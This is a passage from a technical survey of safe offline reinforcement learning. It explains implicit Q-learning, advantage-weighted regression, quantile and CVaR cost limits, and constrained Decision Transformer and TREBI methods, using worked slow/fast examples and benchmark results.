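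Fitting Q(s, a) directly to an upper expectile of r + γQ(s′, a′) would be simpler, since it takes only one regression, but it can overvalue risky actions. The next state s′ depends on chance as well as on the agent's action, so a high target may come from a lucky transition. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 20 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a state worth 0, while another action is reliably worth 4 (ignoring discounting). The first action is worth 2 on average, but its expectile at τ = 0.9 is 10, so the single regression would rank it above the second. Implicit Q-learning averages over next states first, which gives values of 2 and 4, and then applies the expectile only across actions.

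Some upward bias remains because the Q estimates contain errors even for recorded actions. If many actions are equally good and their estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the 0.9 expectile is about 0.86 too high. Kostrikov and colleagues train two Q networks and use the lower estimate, which introduces a downward bias. The fitted V is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the supported optimum.

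They first tested implicit Q-learning in a U-shaped maze, where each move had a 25% chance of sending the agent to a random state. The dataset held 1 optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. A one-step method, which learns the behaviour policy's values and improves on them once, estimated values that fell too quickly with distance from the goal. Implicit Q-learning with τ = 0.95 came close to the optimal values.

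The larger tests used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets that have rewards but no safety costs. The table gives total scores over nine datasets of walking robots and six in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze. Conservative Q-learning is an earlier method that lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the dataset.

| Method | Walking | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 466.7 | 100.2 |
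| One-step improvement | 684.6 | 125.3 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 698.5 | 303.6 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 692.4 | 378.0 |

The walking data include many nearly optimal trajectories, so a single improvement is almost enough. The medium and large mazes have few or none, so the agent must combine parts of different trajectories into a better route, which researchers call stitching. Repeated backups and a high expectile matter in these mazes. Kostrikov and colleagues used τ = 0.9 for the mazes and 0.7 for walking. They tune τ because a higher value approximates the maximum better but makes the regression harder.

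They compare the two losses only in a single remark that expectiles worked "somewhat better" than quantiles, and they give no figures. They also found expectiles more convenient, because the loss is a small change to the squared error that standard methods already use. For a normal distribution, the 0.9 quantile is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean and the 0.9 expectile is 0.86 above it, so a fair comparison would have to tune the level separately for each loss. The remark is weak evidence that expectiles are better in general.

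Later methods have adapted the expectile to safety. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) uses it to learn a safety barrier, a function that is negative in unsafe states, without evaluating unrecorded actions. Constrained implicit Q-learning and FISOR use related regressions for costs, and FISOR reverses the expectile to favour low values. Reinformer and GAS fit expectiles to the returns of recorded trajectories.

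### Regression under a cost limit

With a cost limit, the learner's objective is the highest return among options that meet the limit, so the objective must specify what the limit applies to. Suppose a slow/fast dataset is half slow and half fast, and the limit is again 0.5. Half of the episodes have return 4 and cost 0, a quarter have return 10 and cost 0, and a quarter have return 10 and cost 2.

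One approach keeps only the episodes whose cost is at most 0.5. This leaves a return of 4 with weight 2/3 and a return of 10 with weight 1/3. The expectile condition becomes

τ · (1/3) · (10 − m) = (1 − τ) · (2/3) · (m − 4),

so m = (8 + 2τ)/(2 − τ). The quantile is 4 for τ below 2/3 and 10 above it, and at exactly 2/3 every number from 4 to 10 minimises the loss.

Another approach first averages the cost of each action, as implicit Q-learning does for reward, and then keeps only the actions whose expected cost is within the limit, which here leaves only the slow action.

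| Estimate of the best return | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectile over episodes within the limit | 6 | 8.91 | 9.88 |
| Quantile over episodes within the limit | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Either statistic over actions within the limit | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| True optimum J*(0.5) | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The behaviour policy in this dataset is already optimal for the limit of 0.5. Its average return is 7 and its average cost is 0.5, so averaging over the unfiltered data gives the right answer. Filtering by episode removes the unlucky half of the fast episodes, so the return is computed as if the agent could avoid bad luck. Filtering by action avoids this error, but it also rules out mixing slow and fast actions, which the limit on average cost permits.

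The expectile over episodes equals 7 at τ = 2/3, but only for this dataset and this limit. If 10% of the episodes were fast, the correct τ would be about 0.95, and if 90% were fast, it would be about 0.18, although the true optimum is 7 in every case. A limit of 0.2 keeps the same episodes as a limit of 0.5, so it gives the same estimate at any given τ. But the optimum for a limit of 0.2 is 5.2, which would require τ = 1/3. No τ is correct in general, and choosing the right one requires already knowing J*(κ).

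Both filters also misestimate how the optimum depends on the cost limit κ. The true optimum rises from 4 to 10 between κ = 0 and κ = 1. With τ near 1, filtering by episode gives about 10 for every limit from 0 upwards. Filtering by action gives 4 for every limit below 1 and about 10 from 1 upwards. This jump fails the concavity check from CMDP theory, so a designer could detect the error without knowing the optimum.

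Penalising cost with a multiplier λ avoids both errors here. At λ = 6, slow and fast are each worth 4 after the penalty, so every expectile over actions is 4, and adding λκ = 3 gives 7. At other values of λ, the expectile falls short of the true dual bound. At λ = 3 and τ = 0.9, the penalised values are 4 and 7 and their expectile is 6.7, so the result is 8.2 instead of 8.5. In a longer problem these shortfalls accumulate through the backups, and the result may be too low to serve as an upper bound on J*(κ).

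### Advantage-weighted regression

Implicit Q-learning produces values but no policy. To obtain one, Kostrikov and colleagues use advantage-weighted regression, a method that Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derive from a policy improvement problem. Starting from the behaviour policy π_β, they look for the policy π that solves

maximise E[A(s, a)]

subject to average KL divergence from π_β ≤ ε,

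where the states come from the data, the actions from π, and A is the advantage over π_β's average. As in CPO, using the old states is an approximation that is good only while the two policies are close.

The Lagrangian subtracts the divergence at a price η. The same calculation as for FOCOPS, without the cost, gives

π*(a | s) = π_β(a | s) · exp(A(s, a)/η) / Z(s).

A learner cannot use this formula directly, because it does not know π_β's probabilities. Peng and colleagues therefore choose the network π with the smallest KL divergence from π* to π, which means maximising the average of log π(a | s) over actions from π*. Since π* is a reweighted π_β, that average is also a weighted average over actions from π_β, and the dataset already supplies those. The training objective becomes

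maximise E[exp(A(s, a)/η) · log π(a | s)] over the recorded steps.

This is ordinary imitation learning with larger weights on better actions. The objective omits Z(s), which affects only how much each state counts when the network cannot fit them all.

Peng and colleagues designed the method for an agent that continues to collect data, and they show that it also works on data from a mixture of earlier policies. They keep η fixed and cap the weights, because a few very large weights can destabilise training. Their V is an ordinary average of the recorded returns, so training once on a fixed dataset gives a single step of improvement over the behaviour policy. Implicit Q-learning supplies values closer to the supported optimum, but the extracted policy still depends on η. With a large η, the policy mostly imitates the data and can earn much less than V's estimate.

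A limit on expected cost adds a second price, and the weight on each recorded action becomes

exp([A(s, a) − λA_c(s, a)]/η),

where A_c is the cost advantage. The combination A − λA_c is also what a gradient step on the expected-cost Lagrangian uses, as Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write it out. FOCOPS applies its formula repeatedly, each time starting from the latest policy, but with a fixed dataset the starting point is always π_β. The price λ then has to correct for the composition of the data as well as for the value of cost.

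In the slow/fast problem, the weights multiply the odds of choosing fast by exp((6 − λ)/η), as in FOCOPS. If half of the actions in the data are fast, λ = 6 gives p = 0.5, the optimum. If 90% are fast, λ = 6 makes the weights equal, so the regression copies the data and the expected cost is 0.9. To reach p = 0.5 with η = 1.5, λ must rise to 9.3. A learner therefore cannot set λ to the slope of J*(κ) and must find it by estimating the cost of the resulting policy.

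Luck can also affect the weights. Peng and colleagues estimate advantages from recorded returns, blended with value estimates to reduce noise. If a learner used raw recorded costs for A_c, fast episodes that happened to incur no cost would receive no penalty, whatever the value of λ. With half of the data fast and η = 3, no λ would then bring p below 0.79. The exponential must use the expected cost of an action, which a fitted Q_c provides, rather than the cost of a single episode.

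A policy may still choose unrecorded actions even if training avoids them. Kostrikov and colleagues represent the policy as a normal distribution over actions. If the data mix low and high speeds, the centre of this distribution lies between them, where there may be no recorded actions and no estimate of the cost.

### Limits on the tail of the cost

In implicit Q-learning, the expectile describes how value varies with the choice of action, after averaging over chance. Distributional methods instead use quantiles to estimate how the total cost of a single policy varies by chance. They use this estimate to limit the worst outcomes, so their target is not J*(κ).

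Jung and colleagues limit the outage probability, which is the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold. Requiring this probability to be at most ε is equivalent to requiring the (1 − ε)-quantile of the cost to be at most the threshold. Another common limit is on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst fraction ε of episodes. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) writes it, in terms of the level τ = 1 − ε, as

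CVaR = min over ν of (ν + E[max(0, C − ν)]/(1 − τ)),

where C is the total cost. The best ν is the τ-quantile, and the minimum equals the mean cost plus the lowest quantile loss divided by 1 − τ, so quantile regression yields both measures.

CVaR is never below the corresponding quantile, so a limit on it is stricter. In the slow/fast problem with a threshold of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the outage limit is the 10% cap from the first section, which allows p = 0.2 and a return of 5.2. The worst 10% of episodes then cost 2 on average, so a CVaR limit of 0.5 allows only p = 0.05, for a return of 4.3. If the bad outcome cost 200, the outage limit would still allow p = 0.2, but the CVaR limit would cut p to 0.0005. Jung and colleagues suggest that an insurer setting premiums needs CVaR, while a self-driving car maker that must guarantee an accident probability needs the quantile.

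In *TRC*, Kim and Oh (2023) extend CPO to CVaR. They learn both the expected cost and the expected squared cost, which together give the variance. They assume that the total cost is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, so the CVaR for the worst 10% is m + 1.755σ. Two policies with a mean cost of 10 and standard deviations of 2 and 6 then have CVaRs of about 13.5 and 20.5, although an expected-cost limit treats them alike. Kim and Oh derive an upper bound on a new policy's CVaR and, as CPO does with its own bound, drop the divergence term and keep each update small. They report that TRC satisfied the limits in all their navigation experiments, including one that transferred from simulation to a real wheeled robot, and performed 1.93 times as well as the baselines.

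The normal assumption makes the calculation quick but can overestimate or underestimate the risk. In the variant where fast costs 200 with probability 1 in 200, with p = 0.5, the true CVaR is 5 for the worst 10% of episodes and 50 for the worst 1%. The normal formula gives about 18 and 27. It overestimates the risk at the 10% level and misses almost half of it at the 1% level, where a rare disaster matters most. The off-policy successor to TRC makes the same assumption, and so does WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), a Lagrangian method from 2021.

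Jung and colleagues compared WCSAC with their method, QCPO, which estimates several quantiles of the cost and fits a Weibull distribution, a more flexible curve, to the highest ones. They used three navigation tasks with a cost threshold of 15 and target outage probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. A Lagrangian version of PPO kept the average cost near 15, but about 35% of its episodes exceeded the threshold. WCSAC met its targets on the simplest task but missed them on the other two, even though its CVaR limit should have been stricter than QCPO's limit. QCPO stayed close to the target on all three tasks and earned more reward than WCSAC on the simplest one.

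*Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2024) showed that QCPO's returns were still far from the best achievable. Its method, TQPO, estimates the quantile directly from sampled episodes without assuming a distribution. TQPO also raises λ in small steps and lowers it in larger ones. Without this change, λ would rise sharply early in training, when the cost quantile can be several times the threshold, and then fall slowly, because the quantile cannot drop below zero. The table gives the average return, with the share of episodes within the threshold of 15 in brackets.

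| Task and required share | QCPO | TQPO |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleEnv, 90% | 8.6 (92%) | 16.1 (89%) |
| SimpleEnv, 95% | 2.1 (97%) | 14.2 (95%) |
| DynamicEnv, 90% | 10.0 (91%) | 14.4 (90%) |
| DynamicEnv, 95% | 3.5 (97%) | 12.5 (94%) |
| GremlinEnv, 90% | 0.33 (92%) | 0.77 (90%) |
| GremlinEnv, 95% | −1.43 (94%) | −0.66 (93%) |

TQPO falls one or two points short of the required share in three of the six rows, but this shortfall is small given returns up to seven times as high. Much of the gain comes from the new update of the multiplier λ. In DynamicEnv at 95%, estimating the quantile directly raised the return from 3.5 to 5.3 on its own, and adding the new update raised it to 12.5. QCPO's returns were therefore low more because it trained slowly than because the limit was strict.

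Li and colleagues prove that TQPO converges to the optimum if, among other conditions, the Lagrangian is smooth and strictly concave in the policy's parameters. The slow/fast problem doesn't meet this condition, because the 90% quantile of cost jumps from 0 to 2 when p passes 0.2. Over policies described by a single p, the lowest dual bound is 6.4, at λ = 2.4, while the best return of a safe policy is 5.2. The zero-gap theorem for expected costs does not apply because a quantile is not linear in the occupancy measure, so the dual value can overstate what a safe policy earns.

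Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, add a CVaR penalty to the quantile loss instead of imposing a limit. Their training loss is

(1 − λ) · quantile loss + λ · (CVaR − c_max)²,

where λ is now a fixed weight between 0 and 1 and c_max is a cost threshold. The quantile loss trains a network to predict the distribution of the task objective. The CVaR comes from a smoothed histogram of the safety costs in stored experience.

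In 100 test episodes of a robot navigation task, the agent with the CVaR penalty reached 448 goals, compared with 329 for an agent with a penalty on mean cost and 239 for one with no penalty. Their average safety costs barely differed, at 0.05, 0.06 and 0.05. The experiment is therefore evidence that the CVaR penalty improves task performance, but not that it makes behaviour safer. It is unclear how the penalty produced the gain. Stored costs do not change with the network's parameters, so a penalty computed from them alone would not alter the gradient. CVaR levels of 0.9 and 0.95 gave the same number of goals and average safety cost, but Enwerem and colleagues prefer 0.95 for safety-critical tasks because its risk loss was low.

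## The best safe trajectory in a dataset and policies conditioned on it, 2023

Most of the offline methods described so far train a policy for one cost limit, so changing the limit requires retraining. Three methods from 2023, SaFormer, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) and TREBI, take the limit as an input at deployment. They learn from whole trajectories how behaviour relates to total reward and cost, then generate behaviour for the totals a user requests. CDT uses the best safe trajectory in the dataset in place of an estimated optimum.

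### Imitation with a requested return

SaFormer and CDT both extend *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which ignores costs. It represents a trajectory as a sequence with three items per step: the return-to-go (the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode), the state and the action. A transformer learns to predict the recorded action from the last K steps. This is supervised learning, with no value function or Bellman backup.

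To use the model, the user sets the first return-to-go to the return they want, such as an expert's. After each step the agent subtracts the reward it received, so the return-to-go is always the return still wanted from the rest of the episode. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a graph in which every step earns −1 until the agent reaches a goal. They trained the model only on random walks, yet it produced shortest paths when conditioned on the highest possible return.

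They also compared this with copying the best recorded trajectories. With plentiful data, imitating only the right top percentage of trajectories, such as the best 10% or 25%, matched or beat other offline methods, and the Decision Transformer was usually competitive with it. But finding the right percentage requires trials in the environment.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what such a model learns from unlimited data. For a requested return g, the policy is

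π(a | s, g) = π_β(a | s) · Pr(g | s, a) / Pr(g | s),

where Pr(g | s, a) is the probability that the behaviour policy earns g after taking action a in state s. Like advantage-weighted regression, this reweights the behaviour policy. But an action's weight depends on how often it led to exactly the requested return, not on how much it earns on average.

### SaFormer

*SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds the cost limit and the cost-to-go to the sequence. The cost limit stays constant during an episode, and the cost-to-go is the cost that the agent may still incur. The user does not have to request a return. At each step, SaFormer samples several returns-to-go that fit the remaining cost, and an action for each. A separate critic network predicts the remaining cost after each action. SaFormer discards the actions whose predicted cost is too high and executes the one with the highest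 return-to-go among the rest.

The critic learns by squared-error regression, so it predicts an average. In the slow/fast problem, SaFormer would therefore reject fast and always choose slow, as CPQ does.

The experiments limited simulated robots' total motor torque to the 10th, 20th, 30th or 50th percentile of the recorded costs. On three HalfCheetah datasets, SaFormer met 11 of the 12 limits. It missed the strictest limit on the smallest dataset, with a cost of 4,203 against a limit of 3,928. Some of the limits were easy to meet. On one dataset they ranged from 4,490 to 4,526, and a Decision Transformer with no limit had a cost of 4,532. On another, the loosest limit was above the unconstrained model's cost.

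The critic matters more than the extra inputs. Without it, SaFormer broke 55.6% of the limits in a test on all three robots. For limits below any recorded cost, Zhang and colleagues let SaFormer collect 200 new trajectories and train on them. It then met limits down to 3,700, but collecting the trajectories gave up the safety of learning only from recorded data.

### Frontiers and ε-reducibility

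Liu and colleagues' work on CDT describes a dataset by three functions of the cost limit κ. The Pareto frontier PF(κ) is the highest return of any trajectory whose cost is at most κ. The inverse Pareto frontier IPF(κ) is the highest return of any trajectory whose cost is at least κ. The reward frontier RF(κ) is the highest return at a cost of exactly κ, so it is defined only for costs that occur in the data.

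A dataset is ε-reducible at κ if PF(κ) = IPF(κ) + ε, which makes ε the difference between the two frontiers. Suppose a dataset holds five trajectories:

| Trajectory | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 |
| B | 6 | 50 |
| C | 10 | 45 |
| D | 14 | 70 |
| E | 20 | 65 |

The functions then have these values:

| Limit κ | PF | IPF | RF | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 | 70 | 50 | −20 |
| 10 | 50 | 70 | 45 | −20 |
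| 14 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 20 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 5 |

At κ = 20, the most rewarding trajectory, D, is safe, so a learner that ignores cost and imitates high-return trajectories will probably stay within the limit. At κ = 10, the same learner will imitate D and exceed the limit. Liu and colleagues conjecture that, among datasets for the same task, a smaller ε makes the problem harder.

To test this, they deleted trajectories that were over the limit and had higher returns than those at the limit. On a task with a flying robot, this raised ε, as a fraction of the highest return, from −0.281 to 0.102. Averaged over this task and one other, the cost of an ordinary Decision Transformer fell from 3.58 to 0.97 times the limit, and its reward hardly changed. The result fits the conjecture but is a weak test of it, because the deletion removed the behaviour that a reward-maximising learner would have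 copied.

A lucky episode can also make a hard problem look easy. In the slow/fast problem at κ = 0.5, a fast episode with zero cost makes both PF and IPF equal 10, so ε is 0. If every fast episode cost exactly 1, PF would be 4 and ε would be 4 − 10 = −6. The constrained optimum is 7 in both cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may fail for noisy data and highly random tasks.

### How CDT handles an unattainable request

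CDT gives the Decision Transformer a cost-to-go as well as a return-to-go at each step. A user can then request, for example, a return of 80 at a cost of 10, though no trajectory in the table comes close to this. A model trained only on the recorded pairs might stay within the cost limit but get a lower return, or get a higher return but exceed the limit.

CDT resolves the conflict by adding artificial examples before training. It draws a cost κ between the lowest and highest recorded costs, and a return ρ above RF(κ). Among the recorded trajectories that cost at most κ, it finds the one with the highest return and copies its states and actions. In the copy, it adds ρ minus the trajectory's return to every return-to-go, and κ minus the trajectory's cost to every cost-to-go.

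For the request of 80 at a cost of 10, that trajectory is B, with a return of 50 and a cost of 6. The copy adds 30 to every return-to-go and 4 to every cost-to-go, so it starts with the requested 80 and 10 but keeps B's actions. An agent that repeats those actions sees the same numbers as in the copy, because it subtracts the same rewards and costs at each step. It ends the episode 30 short of the requested return and 4 under the cost limit, so the cost limit takes priority over the requested return.

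CDT's policy is also random. It outputs a normal distribution over actions, and the training objective includes an entropy bonus that discourages narrow distributions. Liu and colleagues suggest that this limits the damage from out-of-distribution actions. In their example, three actions have rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The first two have zero cost, and the third, which is absent from the data, has a cost of 10. If the model wrongly extrapolates that the third action is safe, a deterministic policy always takes it, for an expected cost of 10. A policy that chooses actions in proportion to their rewards takes it half the time, for an expected cost of 5.

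This only halves the harm from the mistake, and randomness can also cause harm. If the model had correctly identified the third action as unsafe, a random policy might still take it, while a deterministic one never would. The argument therefore needs experimental support.

During an episode, CDT subtracts each reward from the requested return and each cost from the requested cost, so the agent must observe both immediately. A large unexpected cost can also leave a request unlike any in the data. If the user asked for a cost of 0.5 and one step has a cost of 2, the requested cost becomes −1.5, which no recorded trajectory has.

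### Results on five tasks

Liu and colleagues tested CDT on five tasks in which simulated cars, drones and a four-legged robot move fast between two boundaries or circle without leaving a safe region. The data came from an agent trained with a PID Lagrangian method. They gradually raised the agent's cost limit so that the trajectories would cover a wide range of costs, then thinned out similar trajectories. The tests used a cost limit of 10, and each result is an average over 20 episodes for each of 3 seeds. Rewards are scaled so that the lowest return in the data is 0 and the highest is 100, and costs are given as multiples of the limit.

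| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 82.99 | 0.72 | 0 |
| CDT without relabelling | 84.97 | 1.54 | 5 |
| CDT without the entropy bonus | 82.48 | 0.74 | 1 |
| CDT with a deterministic policy | 86.02 | 4.55 | 4 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost-to-go | 86.37 | 4.42 | 5 |
| Imitation of safe trajectories | 71.04 | 0.39 | 0 |
| CPQ | 75.92 | 2.84 | 2 |
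| COptiDICE | 50.72 | 2.96 | 3 |

Giving a Decision Transformer the cost limit is not enough to make it safe. Without relabelling, the model broke the limit on every task. Adding relabelling brought its cost within the limit on every task and lowered reward by only 2 points. Making the policy stochastic also helped, although one task exaggerates the effect. The deterministic version's cost was 17.5 times the limit on the car's running task and averaged 1.3 times the limit on the other four. The entropy bonus made little difference.

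CDT does more than copy safe trajectories. On the drone's running task, it earned 63.6, nearly twice what imitating only the safe data earned. Because its policy met the cost limit, its average return on each task is also evidence of a lower bound on J*(10). Nobody computed the optimum, so it is unknown how tight these bounds are.

Two further experiments varied the cost or return requested from a single trained model. In the first, the actual cost rose with the requested cost but stayed within it, then levelled off once requests exceeded the highest recorded cost. In the second, the requested return rose while the requested cost stayed fixed. CDT's reward levelled off and its cost stayed within the limit, but without relabelling, the cost kept rising until it exceeded the limit.

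### The frontier as a lower bound

Liu and colleagues state that PF(κ) is a lower bound on the best return of a policy at limit κ. They assume that, for any recorded trajectory, some policy can reliably reproduce it. This holds if every episode starts in the same state and nothing is random, because the agent can replay the recorded actions. Replaying the frontier trajectory then earns PF(κ) at a cost of at most κ, so J*(κ) is at least PF(κ).

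Even then the bound can be loose. With the five trajectories above and a limit of 10, PF is 50. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start and replays either B or D has an expected cost of (6 + 14)/2 = 10 and an expected return of 60. A limit on expected cost permits this, but the frontier includes only single trajectories. A better lower bound is the highest expected return of any random mixture of recorded trajectories whose expected cost is within the limit.

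When outcomes are random, PF(κ) may not be a lower bound. For example, a lucky fast episode puts PF(0.5) at 10, above the optimum of 7. Random starting states have a similar effect. Suppose half of all episodes start beside the goal and earn 10, while the other half start far away and can earn at most 2, all with zero safety cost. PF(0) is then 10, but no policy averages more than 6.

### Requests that only luck can satisfy

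The frontier's error carries over to the policy. Suppose a user requests a return of 10 at a cost of 0 because the lucky episode seems to show that this is achievable. Every recorded episode with these totals chose fast, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues' formula, extended to cost, gives fast a probability of 1. The agent chooses fast every time, and its expected cost is 1, twice the limit of 0.5. More data does not help, because the formula already assumes unlimited data. Relabelling makes the problem worse, because a request for a return of 12 at a cost of 0 also leads to copies of the lucky episode.

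Requesting a return of 4 at a cost of 0 gives "always slow", and requesting a return of 10 at a cost of 2 gives "always fast". These are the only other totals in the data, so no request that the data support produces the optimal policy, which chooses fast half the time.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that a model trained this way reliably achieves a requested outcome if and only if selecting the trajectories with that outcome leaves the probabilities of the next states unchanged, given what came before. In the slow/fast problem, half of all fast episodes have a cost of 0. Selecting episodes with a cost of 0 removes the other half, so the condition fails and fast always appears safe in the selected data.

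A little randomness can cause a large error. In an example based on one by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one action always returns 0.99, while the other returns 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. The data contain each action equally often. Only the second action can return 1, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always chooses it and gets an average return of 0.01.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the amount by which the policy falls short of the request by

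q · (1/α + 2) · H²,

where H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. In every state and for every action, the outcome differs from its usual one with probability at most q, and the behaviour policy earns the requested return with probability at least α. In the example, q is 0.01 and α is 0.005, so the bound is about 2, which rules out nothing. If q = 0, the policy earns what the user requested, provided that the data contain it.

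That condition can be hard to meet in long tasks. If the behaviour policy has a one-half chance of choosing correctly at each of 20 steps, only about one trajectory in a million gets all 20 right. A method based on Bellman backups needs good examples of each step, but they can come from different trajectories. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned models cannot stitch trajectories together in general, even with infinite data. In their tests, these models did poorly on mazes that require stitching but well on a small set of human demonstrations, where the data were already good.

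Paster and colleagues propose a remedy called ESPER, which sorts trajectories into groups and, during training, penalises any grouping that helps a second network predict the random outcomes. The model then takes as input the average return of a trajectory's group instead of the trajectory's own return. This raised performance from 0.57 to 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048, scored so that the best possible result is 1, and from 0.80 to 0.99 on Connect Four against a random opponent. If a learner grouped the slow/fast episodes by action and averaged their costs too, every fast episode would be assigned a cost of 1, however lucky it was. Only slow would then meet a requested cost of at most 0.5, and it is safe but earns 4 instead of 7.

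Paster and colleagues point out that most offline benchmarks, including simulated walking robots, are deterministic or nearly so. CDT's five tasks are broadly similar, so its good results on them are little evidence of how it would perform in environments where luck matters.

### CDT's filters for lucky trajectories

Liu and colleagues built two safeguards against lucky trajectories. The first attaches an unattainable request to a randomly chosen trajectory near the frontier, favoring closer ones, instead of always using the frontier trajectory itself. The second divides the plane of costs and returns into a grid and discards trajectories in cells that contain very few.

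They tested both safeguards on the drone's running task by relabelling between 0.1% and 2% of the trajectories, making high-cost ones appear to be within the limit. On clean data, CDT earned a reward of 63.6 at a cost of 0.58. With the first safeguard, it averaged 63.2 at a cost of 0.61 across the contaminated datasets and always met the limit. With the second, it averaged 63.4 at a cost of 0.76, but exceeded the limit at the highest level of contamination, with a cost of 1.32. Liu and colleagues do not report how CDT performs on these data without a safeguard, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

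The safeguards work only if lucky outcomes are rare. If half of a slow/fast dataset is fast, a quarter of all episodes are lucky, so a filter that removes sparsely populated cells keeps them. Liu and colleagues also suggest discarding trajectories with improbable transitions, but this would keep the lucky episodes too, because the lucky outcome has a probability of one half. They concede that relabelling may still fail on extremely noisy data.

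The CDT paper lists other limitations too. The method needs more computation than simpler policies and has no theoretical guarantee of safety. A badly chosen request can still degrade its performance, and avoiding every violation remains difficult. Later methods learn the return target from the data instead of leaving it to the user.

### TREBI: planning within a budget

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, present TREBI, which plans whole trajectories. It uses the stricter kind of limit, under which every episode must cost at most κ. TREBI looks for the distribution over trajectories that has the highest expected return, contains only trajectories within κ, and has a KL divergence of at most δ from the distribution p_β that produced the data. The solution gives each trajectory x a probability of

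p*(x) = p_β(x) · exp(R(x)/η) / Z if C(x) ≤ κ, and 0 otherwise,

where R(x) and C(x) are its return and cost, η is a temperature that depends on δ and κ, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

A solution exists if the share of recorded trajectories within the limit is at least e^(−δ). The closest safe distribution to p_β is p_β with the unsafe trajectories removed and the rest rescaled, and its KL divergence from p_β is minus the logarithm of the safe share. If three quarters of the trajectories are safe, δ must be at least 0.29.

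TREBI trains a diffusion model on the dataset to generate trajectories. At each denoising step, it adjusts the trajectory to raise its estimated return and, if its estimated cost is over the budget κ, to lower that cost. The agent executes the first action, observes the cost c and plans again with a budget of (κ − c)/γ. The division by the discount factor γ is needed because costs are now discounted from the next step. Raising the weight on cost improved safety at first, but a weight of 10,000 made both safety and reward worse.

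Planned trajectories meet the limit with probability one, but the episodes that follow may not. In a slow/fast dataset that is half fast, with κ = 0.5 and η = 3, p* chooses fast with probability 0.79, and its fast episodes all cost nothing. When the agent acts on these plans, about 39% of its episodes cost 2. The best policy under an every-episode limit of 0.5 never chooses fast. Planning this way assumes that the agent controls chance, the same error as requesting a return that depends on luck.

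Lin and colleagues address this error in their theory. They bound the difference between the planned return and the return in the real environment by

2R_max/(1 − γ) · [(1 − γ^(L+1)) · √(Lδ/2) + U],

where R_max is the largest reward of a step, L is the length of an episode, and U is an error from limited data that shrinks as the agent's actions become more common in the dataset. The first term in the brackets accounts for planning on luck, and it disappears if the environment is deterministic. Otherwise it is large. With γ = 0.99, L = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, it allows an error of about 447 times R_max, although no discounted return can exceed 100 times R_max. Their separate bound on cost applies to the planned trajectories, so it does not cover the unlucky episodes in the example.

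Lin and colleagues tested five budgets per task in simulation, using data from policies trained without any limit. TREBI exceeded the budgets less often than four other methods and earned competitive rewards. The other methods had particular trouble with low budgets. TREBI is slow to run because each plan requires many denoising steps.

TREBI also ran for ten days on a real advertising platform, where it placed bids for 29,660 advertisers. Each advertiser set a target for return on investment, and TREBI had to maximise total payments while meeting these targets. It raised payments by 7.15% over a Lagrangian version of BCQ and missed the target in 14.69% of cases, compared with 22.94% for the baseline. But the baseline was at a disadvantage because it had trained for a single average budget. BCORLE(λ) is a better comparison because it treats the Lagrange multiplier as part of the state, so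 it can also adapt to new budgets. BCORLE(λ) raised payments by 1.55% and missed the target in 18.66% of cases.

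## How estimates are scored

The constrained optimum J*(κ) is unknown for most of the simulated robots and vehicles used to test these methods. Researchers therefore compare the learned policies' average reward and cost on shared test suites. These scores measure how well a policy performs, but a method can produce a good policy and still misestimate the best achievable return.

### The test suites

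For Safety Gym, the 2019 suite in which CPO did badly, Ray and colleagues recommend three measures: the final policy's return, its cost, and the average cost over all of training. The third matters when an agent trains in the real world, where its early mistakes do harm. Violations can still go unnoticed, because safe periods offset unsafe ones in the average.

*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) combines four agents (a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged ant) with four tasks (circling, gathering, reaching goals and running) to make 16 environments, each with its own cost limit. Gronauer ran five algorithms with four random seeds each and measured safety only at the end of training, assuming that the agent would learn in simulation before deployment. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark comparisons use only the final policy.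 *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added tasks with several agents and tasks where the agent receives only images.

Most work on fixed datasets now uses DSRL, which draws 38 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive.

| Tasks | Number | Trajectories | Cost limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, navigation | 16 | 40,310 | 20, 40, 80 |
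| Safety-Gymnasium, running under a speed limit | 5 | 11,399 | 20, 40, 80 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | 14,498 | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 9,000 | 10, 20, 40 |

The data described in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* come from training runs of constrained algorithms, including CPO, FOCOPS, CVPO and PID Lagrangian methods. The developers raised or lowered the cost limits during these runs. The standard test trains each method with three random seeds for each of three cost limits and runs every resulting policy for 20 episodes. *Beyond Hard Constraints* still used the same numbers in 2026.

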